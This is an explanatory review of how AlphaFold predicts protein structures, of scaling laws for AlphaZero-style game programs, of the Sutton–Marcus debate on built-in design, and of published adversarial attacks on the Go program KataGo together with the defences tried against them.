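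If a protein has two equal halves joined by a hinge, the network might predict each half perfectly but get the hinge angle wrong. Aligning a triangle from the left half then gives zero error for every atom on the left and an error of, say, 8 Å for the atoms on the right. Aligning a triangle from the right half reverses these errors. The average error is 4 Å, all of it from the hinge. A single best overlay of the whole protein would instead spread the error over both halves, making them look wrong even though each is correct.

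FAPE also distinguishes a protein from its mirror image, which would be chemically wrong. An error based only on distances between atoms could not tell them apart, because those distances are the same in both. If an atom sits 3 Å above the plane of a backbone triangle, it sits 3 Å below the plane in the mirror image, and FAPE counts this as an error of 6 Å.

### Recycling and confidence

AlphaFold 2 feeds its output back in as input and reruns the whole network, usually three times. Jumper and colleagues call this recycling. To watch a structure develop, they trained an extra structure module for each of the 48 blocks, which gave them 192 snapshots per protein (48 blocks × 4 passes). For a bacterial protein called LmrP, the network had the right structure within the first few blocks. For ORF8, a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19, it kept rearranging the pieces for almost the full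 depth of the network.

These snapshots show a calculation, not the path a real protein chain takes as it folds, though they look a little like it. Recycling differs from AlphaZero's search because it repeatedly improves one guess and never compares alternative branches.

AlphaFold 2 also estimates its own accuracy for each amino acid. This estimate, called pLDDT, predicts a score called lDDT, which is the percentage of distances from the amino acid to its neighbours that are right, averaged over tolerances of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å. A prediction that gets 60%, 80%, 90% and 100% of the distances right at those tolerances has an lDDT of 82.5. A small network learns to predict this score from training proteins, for which the true score is available.

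On 10,795 protein chains that appeared after the training data ended, the best-fitting line was

lDDT = 0.997 × pLDDT − 1.17.

A chain with a pLDDT of 90 had a true score of about 88.6 on average. The correlation between predicted and true scores was 0.76, so the estimate is good overall but can be far off for an individual protein. Users rely on it heavily because most proteins have no measured structure to compare with.

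### Training and self-distillation

Jumper and colleagues trained the network on structures released up to the end of April 2018. *OpenFold* (Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues, 2024) puts the number of distinct structures at about 132,000. Each training example was a stretch of 256 amino acids cut at random from a protein. The network trained on about 10 million examples in a week on 128 cores of Google's TPU chips, then for four more days on stretches of 384 amino acids.

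DeepMind trained two networks of the same design, using a method called self-distillation. Three-quarters of the second network's training examples were the first network's more confident predictions, and the other quarter were structures determined in the laboratory.

The new network could learn from the teacher's predictions because it had to predict the same structures from less information. The teacher used full alignments, while the new network got only some of the sequences and a fragment of the chain. AlphaZero's training relies on a similar gap, because the search looks further ahead than the network that learns to imitate it.

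Unlike AlphaZero's self-play, self-distillation has no opponent, no search and no outside check on the results. If the teacher predicts wrong structures with high confidence for some family of proteins, the new network learns those errors. The laboratory structures in the training mixture limit this problem, but only for the kinds of protein they cover. Repeating self-distillation many times would therefore not keep raising accuracy in the way that repeated self-play keeps improving AlphaZero's play.

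### The result at CASP in 2020

CASP14, the fourteenth round of CASP, compared 146 entries. Jumper and colleagues report the results as a root-mean-square deviation, √(Σ dᵢ² / n), where n is the number of amino acids compared and dᵢ is the distance between the predicted and measured positions of amino acid *i* after the best overlay of the two structures. For example, distances of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1.5 Å give √(3.75/4), or 0.97 Å. Jumper and colleagues leave out the worst-fitting 5% of each protein because loose ends of the chain can otherwise dominate the score.

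| Median error on 87 protein domains | AlphaFold 2 | Next-best entry |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone | 0.96 Å | 2.8 Å |
| All atoms | 1.5 Å | 3.5 Å |

A carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide, so the typical backbone error was smaller than an atom. CASP ranks groups by adding up how far above or below average each one performed on each target. *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* reports that AlphaFold 2 scored 244.0 and the second-placed team, from David Baker's laboratory, scored 92.1.

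Eighty-seven domains (compact units within proteins) are a small sample, so Jumper and colleagues also tested AlphaFold on whole chains whose structures laboratories had published after the training data's cutoff date. On 3,144 chains with no close relative in the training set, the median backbone error was 1.46 Å. Whole chains are harder to predict than domains because AlphaFold must also position the domains correctly relative to one another. Predicting a chain of 384 amino acids takes about a minute on one graphics chip, plus the time to search the databases.

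### Which parts matter

Jumper and colleagues tested the design by removing parts of it, a procedure called ablation. In most cases, they retrained the network without the part being tested. AlQuraishi has also commented on these tests, as have Ahdritz and colleagues.

| What they removed | Effect on accuracy | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| One of the two kinds of triangle update | Still high, but lower than with both | Jumper and colleagues |
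| Self-distillation | Considerably lower | Jumper and colleagues |
| Spatial attention in the structure module | Almost unchanged | *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* |
| Spatial attention and recycling together | Much lower | *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* |
| The task of restoring hidden letters | Much lower for proteins with few relatives | *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* |
| Templates | Little change unless the alignment is thin or missing | Ahdritz and colleagues |

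Spatial attention had drawn the most interest of any part of AlphaFold before the paper came out, and AlQuraishi was shocked that removing it had so little effect. This is probably because recycling can do much the same job, since accuracy drops noticeably only when both are removed. Removing one part at a time therefore understates the value of any part that has a substitute.

The value of recycling on its own is less clear. AlQuraishi wrote that accuracy stays nearly the same without it, but a reader replied that the published chart shows a large drop. Jumper and colleagues say recycling contributes "markedly", which supports the reader.

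Testing the effect of removing sequence databases did not require retraining AlphaFold. Removing the largest database lowered accuracy on the CASP14 proteins by 0.4 points of GDT, CASP's main score out of 100. Removing MGnify, a database of sequences from environmental samples such as soil and seawater, lowered it by 0.7 points, and removing both lowered it by 6.1. Scores for most proteins hardly changed, but a few fell by more than 20 points. The two databases overlap, so either can usually replace the other, but accuracy falls for proteins with few known relatives when both are missing.

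### Training with less data

DeepMind released AlphaFold 2 without the code needed to train it. Ahdritz and colleagues wrote their own version, OpenFold, and trained it from scratch. *OpenProteinSet* reports that OpenFold averaged 73.8 GDT on 90 domains from the 2022 round of CASP, against 74.6 for AlphaFold 2. The close scores confirm that the published method works when other researchers implement it, although OpenFold's extra training examples were AlphaFold 2's predictions.

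Ahdritz and colleagues then retrained OpenFold on random samples of the laboratory structures, without self-distillation. They stopped each run early because the network reaches about 90% of its final accuracy in 3% of the training time. Accuracy, measured by lDDT on a scale from 0 to 1, reached 0.64 with only 1,000 protein chains and exceeded 0.81 with 10,000, or 7.6% of the data. It peaked at 0.83 with the full data, in a somewhat longer run.

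They compare that last figure with the 0.62 that the first AlphaFold scored at CASP in 2018, and conclude that the new design is 100 times more data-efficient. The factor is rough, because the two scores come from different sets of test proteins. It also counts only structures as data, although each of the 1,000 chains came with an alignment from databases of billions of sequences, and co-evolution in these alignments already carries much of the information about shape. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment does not show that the design would work on molecules without such alignments.

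In a second experiment, Ahdritz and colleagues reduced the variety of the training data. A standard catalogue sorts protein domains into four classes, such as those made mostly of α-helices (coils) or mostly of β-sheets (strands side by side). It divides the classes into 42 architectures, or general arrangements, and then into 1,385 topologies, which also reflect how the pieces connect. The researchers set some categories aside for testing, trained networks on various shares of the rest, and scored them all on the same proteins.

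| Share of remaining categories used | lDDT, by topology | lDDT, by architecture |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.806 | 0.795 |
| 50% | 0.786 | 0.763 |
| 10% | 0.678 | 0.627 |
| 5% | 0.567 | 0.586 |

Reducing the variety of protein chains in the training data worsened results more than reducing their number. A network trained on about 6,400 chains from a tenth of the topologies did worse than one trained on 5,000 chains picked at random. But the decline was gradual, and the network in the bottom right cell of the table had trained on a single architecture.

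The most extreme test removed nearly all β-sheets or nearly all α-helices from the training data. Networks trained this way still scored above 0.7 on proteins that contain both. One trained mostly on helices put the strands of an unfamiliar protein in roughly the right places, but too imprecisely to form proper sheets. Ahdritz and colleagues infer that the network learns mainly from local patterns, which recur in proteins with very different overall shapes. This would explain how it can predict new folds. All the test proteins had evolved and had relatives to align, so the result covers only new shapes within a familiar kind of problem.

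The order in which OpenFold learned fits this account. Early in training, it predicted fragments of ten amino acids fairly well, but its predictions of whole proteins were still almost entirely wrong. It learned helices first, then sheets, then other elements, roughly in order of how common they are.

### What AlphaFold 3 changed

DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs designed AlphaFold 3 to handle DNA, RNA, metal ions and small molecules as well as proteins (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024, *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*). The program splits its input into units called tokens. *The Illustrated AlphaFold* explains that a token is one amino acid, one letter of DNA or RNA, or, for everything else, a single atom.

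The network relies less on the alignment than before. Four simple blocks process it and pass the results to the pair table, and then the network discards the alignment. A new stack, the "pairformer", does most of the processing, using the pair table and the target's own sequence. Abramson and colleagues made these changes partly because a drug molecule has no evolutionary relatives, and the old design would have needed many special cases.

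The structure module is gone too. Its rigid triangles suit amino acids but not arbitrary molecules, so AlphaFold 3 predicts atom positions directly with a diffusion model, the technique behind many image generators. In training, the program adds random noise to the coordinates of a measured structure:

noisy position = true position + σ × random number

The network learns to recover the true positions for many values of σ. Small values train it to correct details such as chemical bond lengths, while large values train it to predict the overall layout. To make a prediction, the program starts from a random cloud of atoms and removes the noise in many small steps.

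A diffusion model produces a different structure from each random start, so users can generate many and keep the one with the highest confidence. It can also produce neat structure in parts of a protein that are actually floppy. To discourage this, DeepMind added predictions from a version of AlphaFold 2, which draws floppy regions as long loose ribbons, to the training data. Through this distillation, the new model learned to draw them the same way.

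Abramson and colleagues report that AlphaFold 3 beat specialised programs at several tasks. It was far more accurate than standard docking programs at predicting how small molecules bind to proteins, even though those programs start from the protein's measured structure and AlphaFold 3 did not. It also beat dedicated tools at predicting the structures of proteins bound to DNA or RNA, and was substantially better than the earlier AlphaFold at predicting how antibodies attach to their targets. AlphaFold 3 is broader than AlphaFold 2 but still narrow, since all these tasks involve predicting the positions of atoms.

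### The current state of structure prediction

By the sixteenth round of CASP, in 2024, predictions of single-protein structures had little room left to improve. Kryshtafovych (2025), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, reports no significant gain over the previous round and attributes this to experimental error, since predictions for most proteins probably already match experiments as closely as that error allows. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* found that at least one entrant predicted the correct fold for every target. The top three groups all came from the Yang lab, and many entrants had built on AlphaFold 3.

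Complexes of several proteins remain harder to predict than single proteins. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* classed more than 30% of the targets as highly challenging, and each group predicted only about a quarter of these correctly. Many of the hard targets involved antibodies. An antibody and the virus protein it attaches to have not evolved together over long periods, so their alignments don't show which positions touch. The best groups beat AlphaFold's standard output by improving the alignments, choosing which parts of a protein to model, and generating huge numbers of candidate structures. RNA was harder still, and deep learning predicted it no better than older methods did.

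Results from the seventeenth round have begun to appear. Mao and Yang (2026), writing in Chinese for the news agency Xinhua, report that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin took first place in several categories, including single proteins, complexes and antibody complexes. Its system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs in parallel and selects the best of the structures they predict. The supercomputer centre supplied the information, and the article gives rankings but no accuracy scores, so it doesn't show how much the field has improved since 2024.

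Several newer programs have overtaken AlphaFold 3 on antibodies. Tamarind Bio's *The Open Models that Outperform AlphaFold3* tested three of them on 172 places where an antibody meets its target. The company has a commercial interest in such models because it runs them for customers, though it says it was sceptical at first.

| Program | Share of interfaces predicted successfully |
|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 (earlier published result) | 47.9% |
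| Protenix-v2 | 67.1% |
| ESMFold2 | 71.1% |
| OpenDDE | 76.1% |

Callaway and Naddaf (2026) report in *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* that ESMFold2 generated an open atlas that greatly expands the number of predicted structures. The original ESMFold replaced the alignment of related sequences with a language model trained on protein sequences. This model learns evolutionary patterns during training, so it doesn't have to look up related sequences for each prediction.

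Isomorphic Labs announced its own successor to AlphaFold 3, the Drug Design Engine, in February 2026. The company reported that it was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a difficult set of proteins and drug-like molecules. It has kept the system private, so other laboratories cannot run it on their own test cases as they can with the open programs.

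## How much comes from compute and how much from design

A program can improve through better design or more computation. Researchers measure the effect of computation by keeping the design fixed and varying how much computation they use. If performance follows a simple formula over a wide range, they call the formula a scaling law and use it to predict the result of a large training run from several small ones.

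### AlphaZero on Hex boards of different sizes

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how AlphaZero's strength depends on training compute and the difficulty of the game. Jones used Hex, in which two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Hex works on a board of any size, so Jones could make the game harder without changing its rules. Another program, MoHex, plays perfectly on boards up to 9 × 9. Jones set perfect play at an Elo of 0, so weaker programs have negative ratings.

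Jones trained about 200 networks, ranging from one layer with a single unit to eight layers of 1,024 units, on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. Copies saved during training brought the number of players to 2,800, and every pair on the same board size played 1,024 games.

The best rating for a given amount of compute followed the same pattern on every board. With very little training, programs played no better than random. Past a threshold, the rating rose by about 500 points for each tenfold increase in training compute, until the programs played perfectly.

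Doubling compute therefore adds 500 × log₁₀ 2, or about 150 Elo points. By the Elo formula, the program with twice the compute should score 1 / (1 + 10^(−150/400)), or about 70%. Jones rounds this to two-thirds, which matches the win rate in a toy game where each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins. If one player draws 200 numbers and the other 100, the first holds the highest of the 300 two times in three. Perhaps a Hex program also has a pool of strategies that grows with its compute, but Jones accepts that the match may be a coincidence.

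On the rising part of the curve, the fitted formula is

Elo = 510 × log₁₀(training compute) − 430 × (board size) − 4,400.

Each step up in board size lowers playing strength by 430 points, and making up the loss takes 10^(430/510), or about 7 times as much compute. Two more steps, from 9 × 9 to 11 × 11, would multiply the compute needed for perfect play by 7 × 7 = 49, although the board has only about 50% more cells. Jones's fastest program learned near-perfect 9 × 9 play in just under three hours on one graphics card. If training time grew at the same rate, 11 × 11 would take about six days.

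Jones did not train on boards that large but tested the method on smaller ones. Formulas fitted to small boards predicted the results on larger boards well, and the errors shrank quickly with each board size added to the fit. The curves also had no sudden jumps of the kind that might have appeared if a program had learned some key idea.

### Training against search

AlphaZero also uses compute when it plays. Jones tested the 9 × 9 programs with searches of 1 to 512 positions per move and found that ten times as much training compute could replace about fifteen times as much compute during play, until the search was down to one position. With ten times the training compute, a program that had needed to search 450 positions per move could reach the same strength by searching about 30.

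Whether more training or more search uses less total compute depends on how many games the program will play. If training takes 1,000 units of compute and the searches in one game take 1 unit, ten times the training adds 9,000 units and saves 14/15 of a unit per game, so it reduces total compute only after about 9,600 games. Jones was surprised that a little extra search could replace so much training, and suggests this is because a search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play in all of them.

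Longer searches bring diminishing gains. Braun (2026) trained an AlphaZero-style chess program for *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* and tested the same network with different amounts of search.

| Simulations per move | Elo | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | – |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

These ratings come from matches against Stockfish with a fixed limit on its search, so they are not comparable with AlphaZero's. Jones's exchange rate comes from searches of at most 512 positions and may not hold for searches as long as Braun's.

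### Larger networks

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained AlphaZero on Connect Four and on Pentago, a game of lining up five pieces on a board with rotating quarters. They convert each Elo rating into a playing strength γ = 10^(Elo/400), so that a player with strength γ₁ scores γ₁ / (γ₁ + γ₂) on average against one with strength γ₂. A fixed Elo gain for each tenfold increase then becomes a power law:

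- γ ∝ N^0.88, where N is the number of weights and training compute is plentiful.
- γ ∝ C^0.55, where C is training compute and the network has the best size for that budget.

The exponents were almost identical for the two games, and both laws held until the programs approached perfect play. Doubling the number of weights gives an expected score of 65% against the smaller network (2^0.88 / (1 + 2^0.88)). Doubling the compute gives 59%.

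Compute increased playing strength much more in Hex. An exponent of 0.55 means 220 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute, less than half of the 500 Jones found in Hex. Neumann and Gros calculate that Jones's data imply an exponent of about 1.3, while the two-thirds rule would need an exponent of 1. They do not know why Jones's result differs, but mention two possible reasons: the choice of game, and that Jones varied the depth of the networks as well as their width.

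The two laws together imply that the best network size grows as C^(0.55/0.88), or roughly C^0.62. With ten times the compute, a designer should make the network about four times larger and spend the rest on more self-play. If this rule carried over to chess, shogi and Go, AlphaZero would have played better for the same training compute with networks up to 100 times larger. It may not carry over, because those games are much bigger than Connect Four and AlphaZero used a different type of network. A larger network also evaluates fewer positions in the time allowed for a move. When Braun continued training with a larger chess network, it caught up with the smaller one but did not overtake it.

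### Games where larger networks get worse

In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024), the same researchers tried to explain these scaling laws by how often positions occur. Every game of Connect Four starts from the empty board, and the games then branch out, so a few positions are very common and an enormous number are rare. They found that the frequency of the *n*th most common position is roughly proportional to 1/*n*. Word frequencies follow the same pattern, known as Zipf's law.

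The networks were most accurate on the most common positions, even though these come early in the game and are the hardest to work out by search. Larger networks were also accurate on rarer positions. This may explain the diminishing returns, since each increase in size improves play in positions that come up less often. To test the link, Neumann and Gros varied how randomly the programs chose their moves in matches. This changed how often positions occurred, and the scaling law changed too, even in a range where move quality stayed the same.

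In checkers and Oware, a seed-capturing game, strength rose with network size up to a point and then fell. Players in both games remove pieces until the board is almost empty. As a result, many different games end in the same few positions, which become some of the most common in the training data. The larger Oware networks evaluated endings more accurately than the smaller ones did, but openings less accurately. The largest network learned to evaluate openings early in training and later lost some of that ability. The improvement in endings did not make up for the loss in openings, because even a poorly guided search can handle a simple ending.

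The suggested cause is that openings are easier to forget, because their results change as the program improves while the results of endings are fixed. This explanation is incomplete, since removing all late positions from training does not solve the problem. Games of chess and Go don't converge on a few endings in this way.

### Later tests of the laws

*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to two single-player video games. To calculate Elo ratings, the researchers ran pairs of programs on the same levels and counted the higher score as a win. Elo rose by 241 points per tenfold increase in compute in one game and 224 in the other. A formula fitted to small runs predicted the ratings of runs 100 times larger, though its predictions were about 80 points too high in both games.

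In Craftax, one of the games, the larger of two networks was ahead at 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations, behind at 3 × 10¹⁴ and ahead again at 10¹⁵. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the programs were replacing one skill, fighting, with a more rewarding one, entering a dungeon. The switch needed no extra capacity, so the smaller network benefited from training on more of the game for the same compute. They doubt that one scaling law applies to every environment.

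### Proteins

More compute lets AlphaZero generate new games to train on, but it cannot produce new measured structures for AlphaFold. It can allow AlphaFold a larger network, more passes through the same structures, or training on another program's predictions.

DeepMind trained an AlphaFold 2 network for about 11 days on 128 chip cores. If each core ran at its maximum of about 60 trillion operations per second, the total would be about 7 × 10²¹ operations. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's use of computing power, estimates that training the language model GPT-4o took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, over 5,000 times as many, and that training Grok 4, another language model, took about 5 × 10²⁶, nearly 70,000 times as many. The gap is widening because compute for the largest specialised protein models has recently grown about 2.2 times a year, according to Epoch AI, compared with about five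 times for leading language models.

Structure-prediction models still improve as they get larger. *SeedFold* (2025), from ByteDance, describes a model based on AlphaFold 3's design. Widening its pair table from 128 to 256 numbers per cell improved accuracy considerably, but widening it further to 512 helped less. Adding layers helped less than adding width. Laboratories had measured only 180,540 of the 26.5 million structures in the training set. The rest were AlphaFold 2 predictions, but the developers drew half of the training examples from the measured structures.

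Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleFold*, tested whether size can replace AlphaFold's special design. Their model at Apple has no alignment, pair table or triangle updates. It uses standard transformer blocks, the general-purpose design behind language models, and gets information about each sequence from a language model already trained on proteins. On 70 proteins from the 2020 round of CASP, the average GDT scores were:

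| Model | Weights | GDT |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleFold | 100 million | 51.3 |
| SimpleFold | 360 million | 58.5 |
| SimpleFold | 700 million | 59.1 |
| SimpleFold | 1.1 billion | 60.7 |
| SimpleFold | 1.6 billion | 63.0 |
| SimpleFold | 3 billion | 63.9 |
| AlphaFold 2 | – | 78.3 |

A thirtyfold increase in size added 12.6 points and left a gap of 14.4 points to AlphaFold 2. The largest version also trained on about four times as many structures as the others, so size does not account for all of the gain. On an easier set of proteins, the gap was only about four points.

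The evidence on whether scaling improves protein language models, which learn from sequences alone, is mixed. *A Comprehensive Review of Protein Language Models* (2025) concludes that they are undertrained and would gain substantially from further scaling. *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models* (Spinner, DeBenedictis and Hudson, 2025) compared 14 models trained on yearly versions of a sequence database from 2011 to 2024. The models got worse at predicting the laboratory-measured effects of mutations between the 2018 and 2021 versions, although the database grew by a billion sequences.

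The best of these models had an average correlation of 0.38 with the laboratory results. When Spinner and colleagues trained a simple formula on top of the models, the correlation rose to 0.52 with 10% of the measurements and about 0.68 with 80%. These figures are somewhat inflated because the same position in a protein could appear in both training and testing. Both findings may be right, because the review relies largely on how well models predict sequences, and a model can get better at that without getting better at predicting what a mutation does.

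### Sutton against Marcus

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in the essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods which make use of growing compute win in the long run. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Compute keeps getting cheaper.
2. Building human knowledge of a subject into a program helps in the short run.
3. Those gains level off, and the built-in knowledge can make it harder to use more compute.
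4. Search and learning keep improving as compute grows.
5. Researchers should therefore build in ways of discovering knowledge, and leave out the knowledge itself.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had argued for more built-in structure a year earlier, in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018):

1. DeepMind presented its Go and chess programs as starting from a blank slate.
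2. But people supplied the tree search, the rules and a network design suited to a board. The programs learned none of these.
3. This built-in structure was essential to their success.
4. Problems less tidy than board games may need even more of it.
5. Researchers should therefore study what to build in, instead of trying to build in as little as possible.

Sutton and Marcus disagree partly about what counts as built-in knowledge. Sutton names search as one of the two great general methods, while Marcus counts it as innate structure. Search added more than 2,000 Elo points to AlphaGo Zero's rating, which fits both views. But AlphaZero succeeded without any human judgements about good play, which supports Sutton.

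Jones's Hex experiments and Neumann and Gros's Connect Four experiments used networks that connect every unit in one layer to every unit in the next, with no built-in information about which cells are neighbours. The best of these networks still reached perfect or nearly perfect play, so built-in board geometry is unnecessary on small boards. It may matter more on a 19 × 19 Go board, which has over four times as many points as Jones's largest Hex board.

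Good engineering can also save a lot of compute. Braun trained the chess program in 2.5 days on eight consumer graphics cards, for a rental cost of $43.20, whereas DeepMind used 5,000 chips to generate AlphaZero's games. The cost excludes the experiments that led to the final design. In one of these, Braun saved compute by leaving late positions out of the main training data and searching them less. The program then often failed to win from winning positions, and about 30% of games reached the length limit without a result. Braun fixed this by restoring the late positions and judging unfinished games with a full search, which required no expert opinion about chess. Sutton's argument allows for this kind of design work, which more compute alone would not have replaced.

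AlphaFold fits Marcus's argument better. Removing several of its built-in parts lowered its accuracy, and OpenFold's results when trained on only 1,000 protein chains suggest that good design can replace much laboratory data. However, these tests kept the scale of training roughly fixed, so they don't address Sutton's claim about what happens as compute grows.

Later models have come closer to the general design Sutton favors. AlphaFold 3 dropped the rigid triangles, and SimpleFold dropped nearly everything specific to proteins. But SimpleFold is less accurate than AlphaFold 2, and it learned mostly from structures that AlphaFold 2 and a similar program had predicted. Part of what AlphaFold's designers built in therefore reached SimpleFold through its training data. Sutton's argument is weakest where compute cannot produce the missing data, as with measured protein structures.

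### Chess without search

*Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (Ruoss et al., Google DeepMind, 2024) describes a transformer with 270 million weights that plays chess without looking ahead. The chess engine Stockfish evaluated the legal moves in positions from 10 million human games, which gave about 15 billion training examples. The network learned to predict these evaluations, and it plays the move with the highest predicted value. It reached a rating of 2,895 in fast online games against humans and beat AlphaZero's network when both played without search. Strong play required both a large enough network and enough data.

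This supports Sutton's view that a general network with enough data doesn't need specialised design. But the system as a whole still depended on search. Stockfish searched for about 50 milliseconds to produce each evaluation in the training data, or roughly 24 years of computing in total. Ruoss and colleagues moved the search from playing to preparing the training data, much as AlphaZero's training moves some of what its search finds into the network. The network also relied indirectly on specialised design, because Stockfish contains decades of human work on chess programming.

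The choice of input mattered too. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (Junkin and Nathanson, 2025) trained a language model with 1.3 billion weights on the same Stockfish-labelled positions, and it reached an estimated rating of 2,630. A model given the list of moves so far, instead of the current board, was about 500 points weaker and chose Stockfish's preferred move 40% of the time, compared with 58% for the language model. The two models trained on different data, so the input may not explain the whole gap, but a network given a list of moves has to work out where the pieces are before it can choose a move.

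Neumann and Gros report that the network of Ruoss and colleagues solved chess puzzles better when all positions appeared equally often in its training than when they appeared as often as they do in human games. Equal sampling left less of the training for common openings and more for unusual positions like those in puzzles.

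## Where the systems fail inside their own domains

A Go program can beat every human in ordinary games and still lose to an opponent that steers it into positions it evaluates incorrectly. AlphaFold has similar weaknesses, mostly with proteins unlike the ones laboratories have already measured.

### An attack on a superhuman Go program

KataGo is a free Go program that learns by self-play, much as AlphaZero did. With 4,096 simulations per move, it is much stronger than the best human players. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained other programs solely to beat it (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2023).

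The attacking program started with random weights and trained against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of against itself. It learned only from its own moves, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run that network on any position, but the attack did not use its weights directly. Training began against an early version of KataGo, because a beginner would lose every game to the full program, and moved to a stronger version each time the attacker won often enough. Towards the end of training, KataGo also searched more before each move.

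The first attacker used 0.13% as much training compute as KataGo and beat it in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and this attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early. After its last move, KataGo predicted on average that it would win by about 134 points, but it was one move away from losing by 86. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change. The attacker lost all 1,600 test games against the repaired program.

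They repeated the training against the repaired program, using about 14% of KataGo's training compute, and the new attacker found a different weakness. To follow it, a reader needs only one rule of Go. Connected stones of the same colour form a group, and the opponent captures the group by occupying every empty point next to it. The attack goes like this:

1. The attacker places a small group of stones that looks lost. KataGo surrounds it, and KataGo's own stones join up into a ring.
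2. Over the next hundred moves or so, the attacker surrounds the ring from the outside.
3. The attacker fills the last empty points beside the ring and captures it. The ring is so large that this decides the game.

KataGo could usually save the ring by capturing the small group inside it. In one game that the team's Go expert analysed, even a player with only a few months' experience might have found a saving move. But KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

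The ring shape seems to cause the error. Wang and colleagues took positions from these games and changed one or two stones to break the ring, choosing changes that had almost no effect on who was winning or which moves were best. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the original and altered positions completely differently.

| KataGo's simulations per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
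| None | 100% | 1,048 |
| 4,096 | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The last two rows come from only 50 games each, so their margins of error are about 11 and 12 percentage points. More search clearly helps KataGo, but ten million simulations take over an hour per move on a fast home computer. Until a search reaches the capture, it relies on the network's evaluations, which are wrong. The attacker also learned to bring about the decisive mistake earlier. In games it won, that mistake came about 6 moves before the capture against a KataGo with little search and about 8 moves before it against the version with ten million simulations. Wang and colleagues took five games KataGo had lost and gave it a billion simulations at the last point where it could still have won, and it chose a losing move every time.

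The attacker played more than 2,300 games on a public server and ranked around 17 kyu, a novice's level. Novices can beat it, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals, so strength in Go is not fully transitive even near the top.

People can carry out the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it from the attacker's games and won 14 of 15 against the strongest program available on the same server, a customised KataGo. Pelrine also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost certainly beat anyone. Pelrine also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each ran 100,000 simulations per move.

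DeepMind never released AlphaZero for outsiders to test, so the closest evidence comes from Timbers and colleagues, who attacked a replica of it with a method similar to the one used against KataGo. Wang and colleagues report that the attack won 90% of games when the replica played without search and 65% when it ran 800 simulations per move. This result shows that AlphaZero's method leaves weaknesses similar to KataGo's. It doesn't show that they persist when the system searches for longer, because at 800 simulations the replica plays at about the level of a strong professional.

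Go programs had shown odd weaknesses before. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) notes that ELF OpenGo, an open program built on AlphaZero's method, often misplayed ladders, the long chases that AlphaGo Zero was also slow to learn. The study analyses 83 problems about whether a group of stones can survive. Exact solvers have proved the answer to each one, so researchers can check a network against these proofs instead of relying on another network's evaluation.

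### Three defences

KataGo's developer and other researchers tried to remove the weakness. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences by training new attackers against each.

| Defence | Attack | Simulations per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training compute, as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known positions, December 2023 | gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
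| Known positions, December 2023 | ring | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Known positions, May 2024 | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | ring, final attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| New network design | ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

**Training on known positions.** From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of its self-play games, at first 0.08% and later a few tenths of a percent, from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original attacker soon won almost no games. But Tseng and colleagues trained new attackers that beat the improved KataGo, mostly with rings of a slightly different shape. One instead used the Go rule that forbids moves repeating an earlier board position. KataGo gave away two stones, apparently in order to capture one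 back, but the rule blocked the recapture, and a group of the attacker's stones that had seemed lost survived. The developer added examples of the new attacks to KataGo's training, but a further attacker still won 56% of games against the version from May 2024.

Tseng and colleagues then spent nine rounds alternating between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training the attacker against the new KataGo. In each round, 18% of KataGo's training games were against the attacker and the rest were self-play. With at least 16 simulations per move, each new KataGo usually beat all the earlier attackers. The next attacker changed the size or position of the ring, or the stones inside it, and often started winning again. A person would hardly notice these differences and could defend in the same way each time.

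The final version of KataGo with this defence was weaker than the undefended one, which won 66% of their games at 4,096 simulations, a difference of about 115 Elo points. Training the attackers took 18 times as much compute as training the defenders, which limited how many variants KataGo could see. The defence still helped against the separately trained attacker in the table, which won only 4% of games when KataGo had 4,096 simulations per move.

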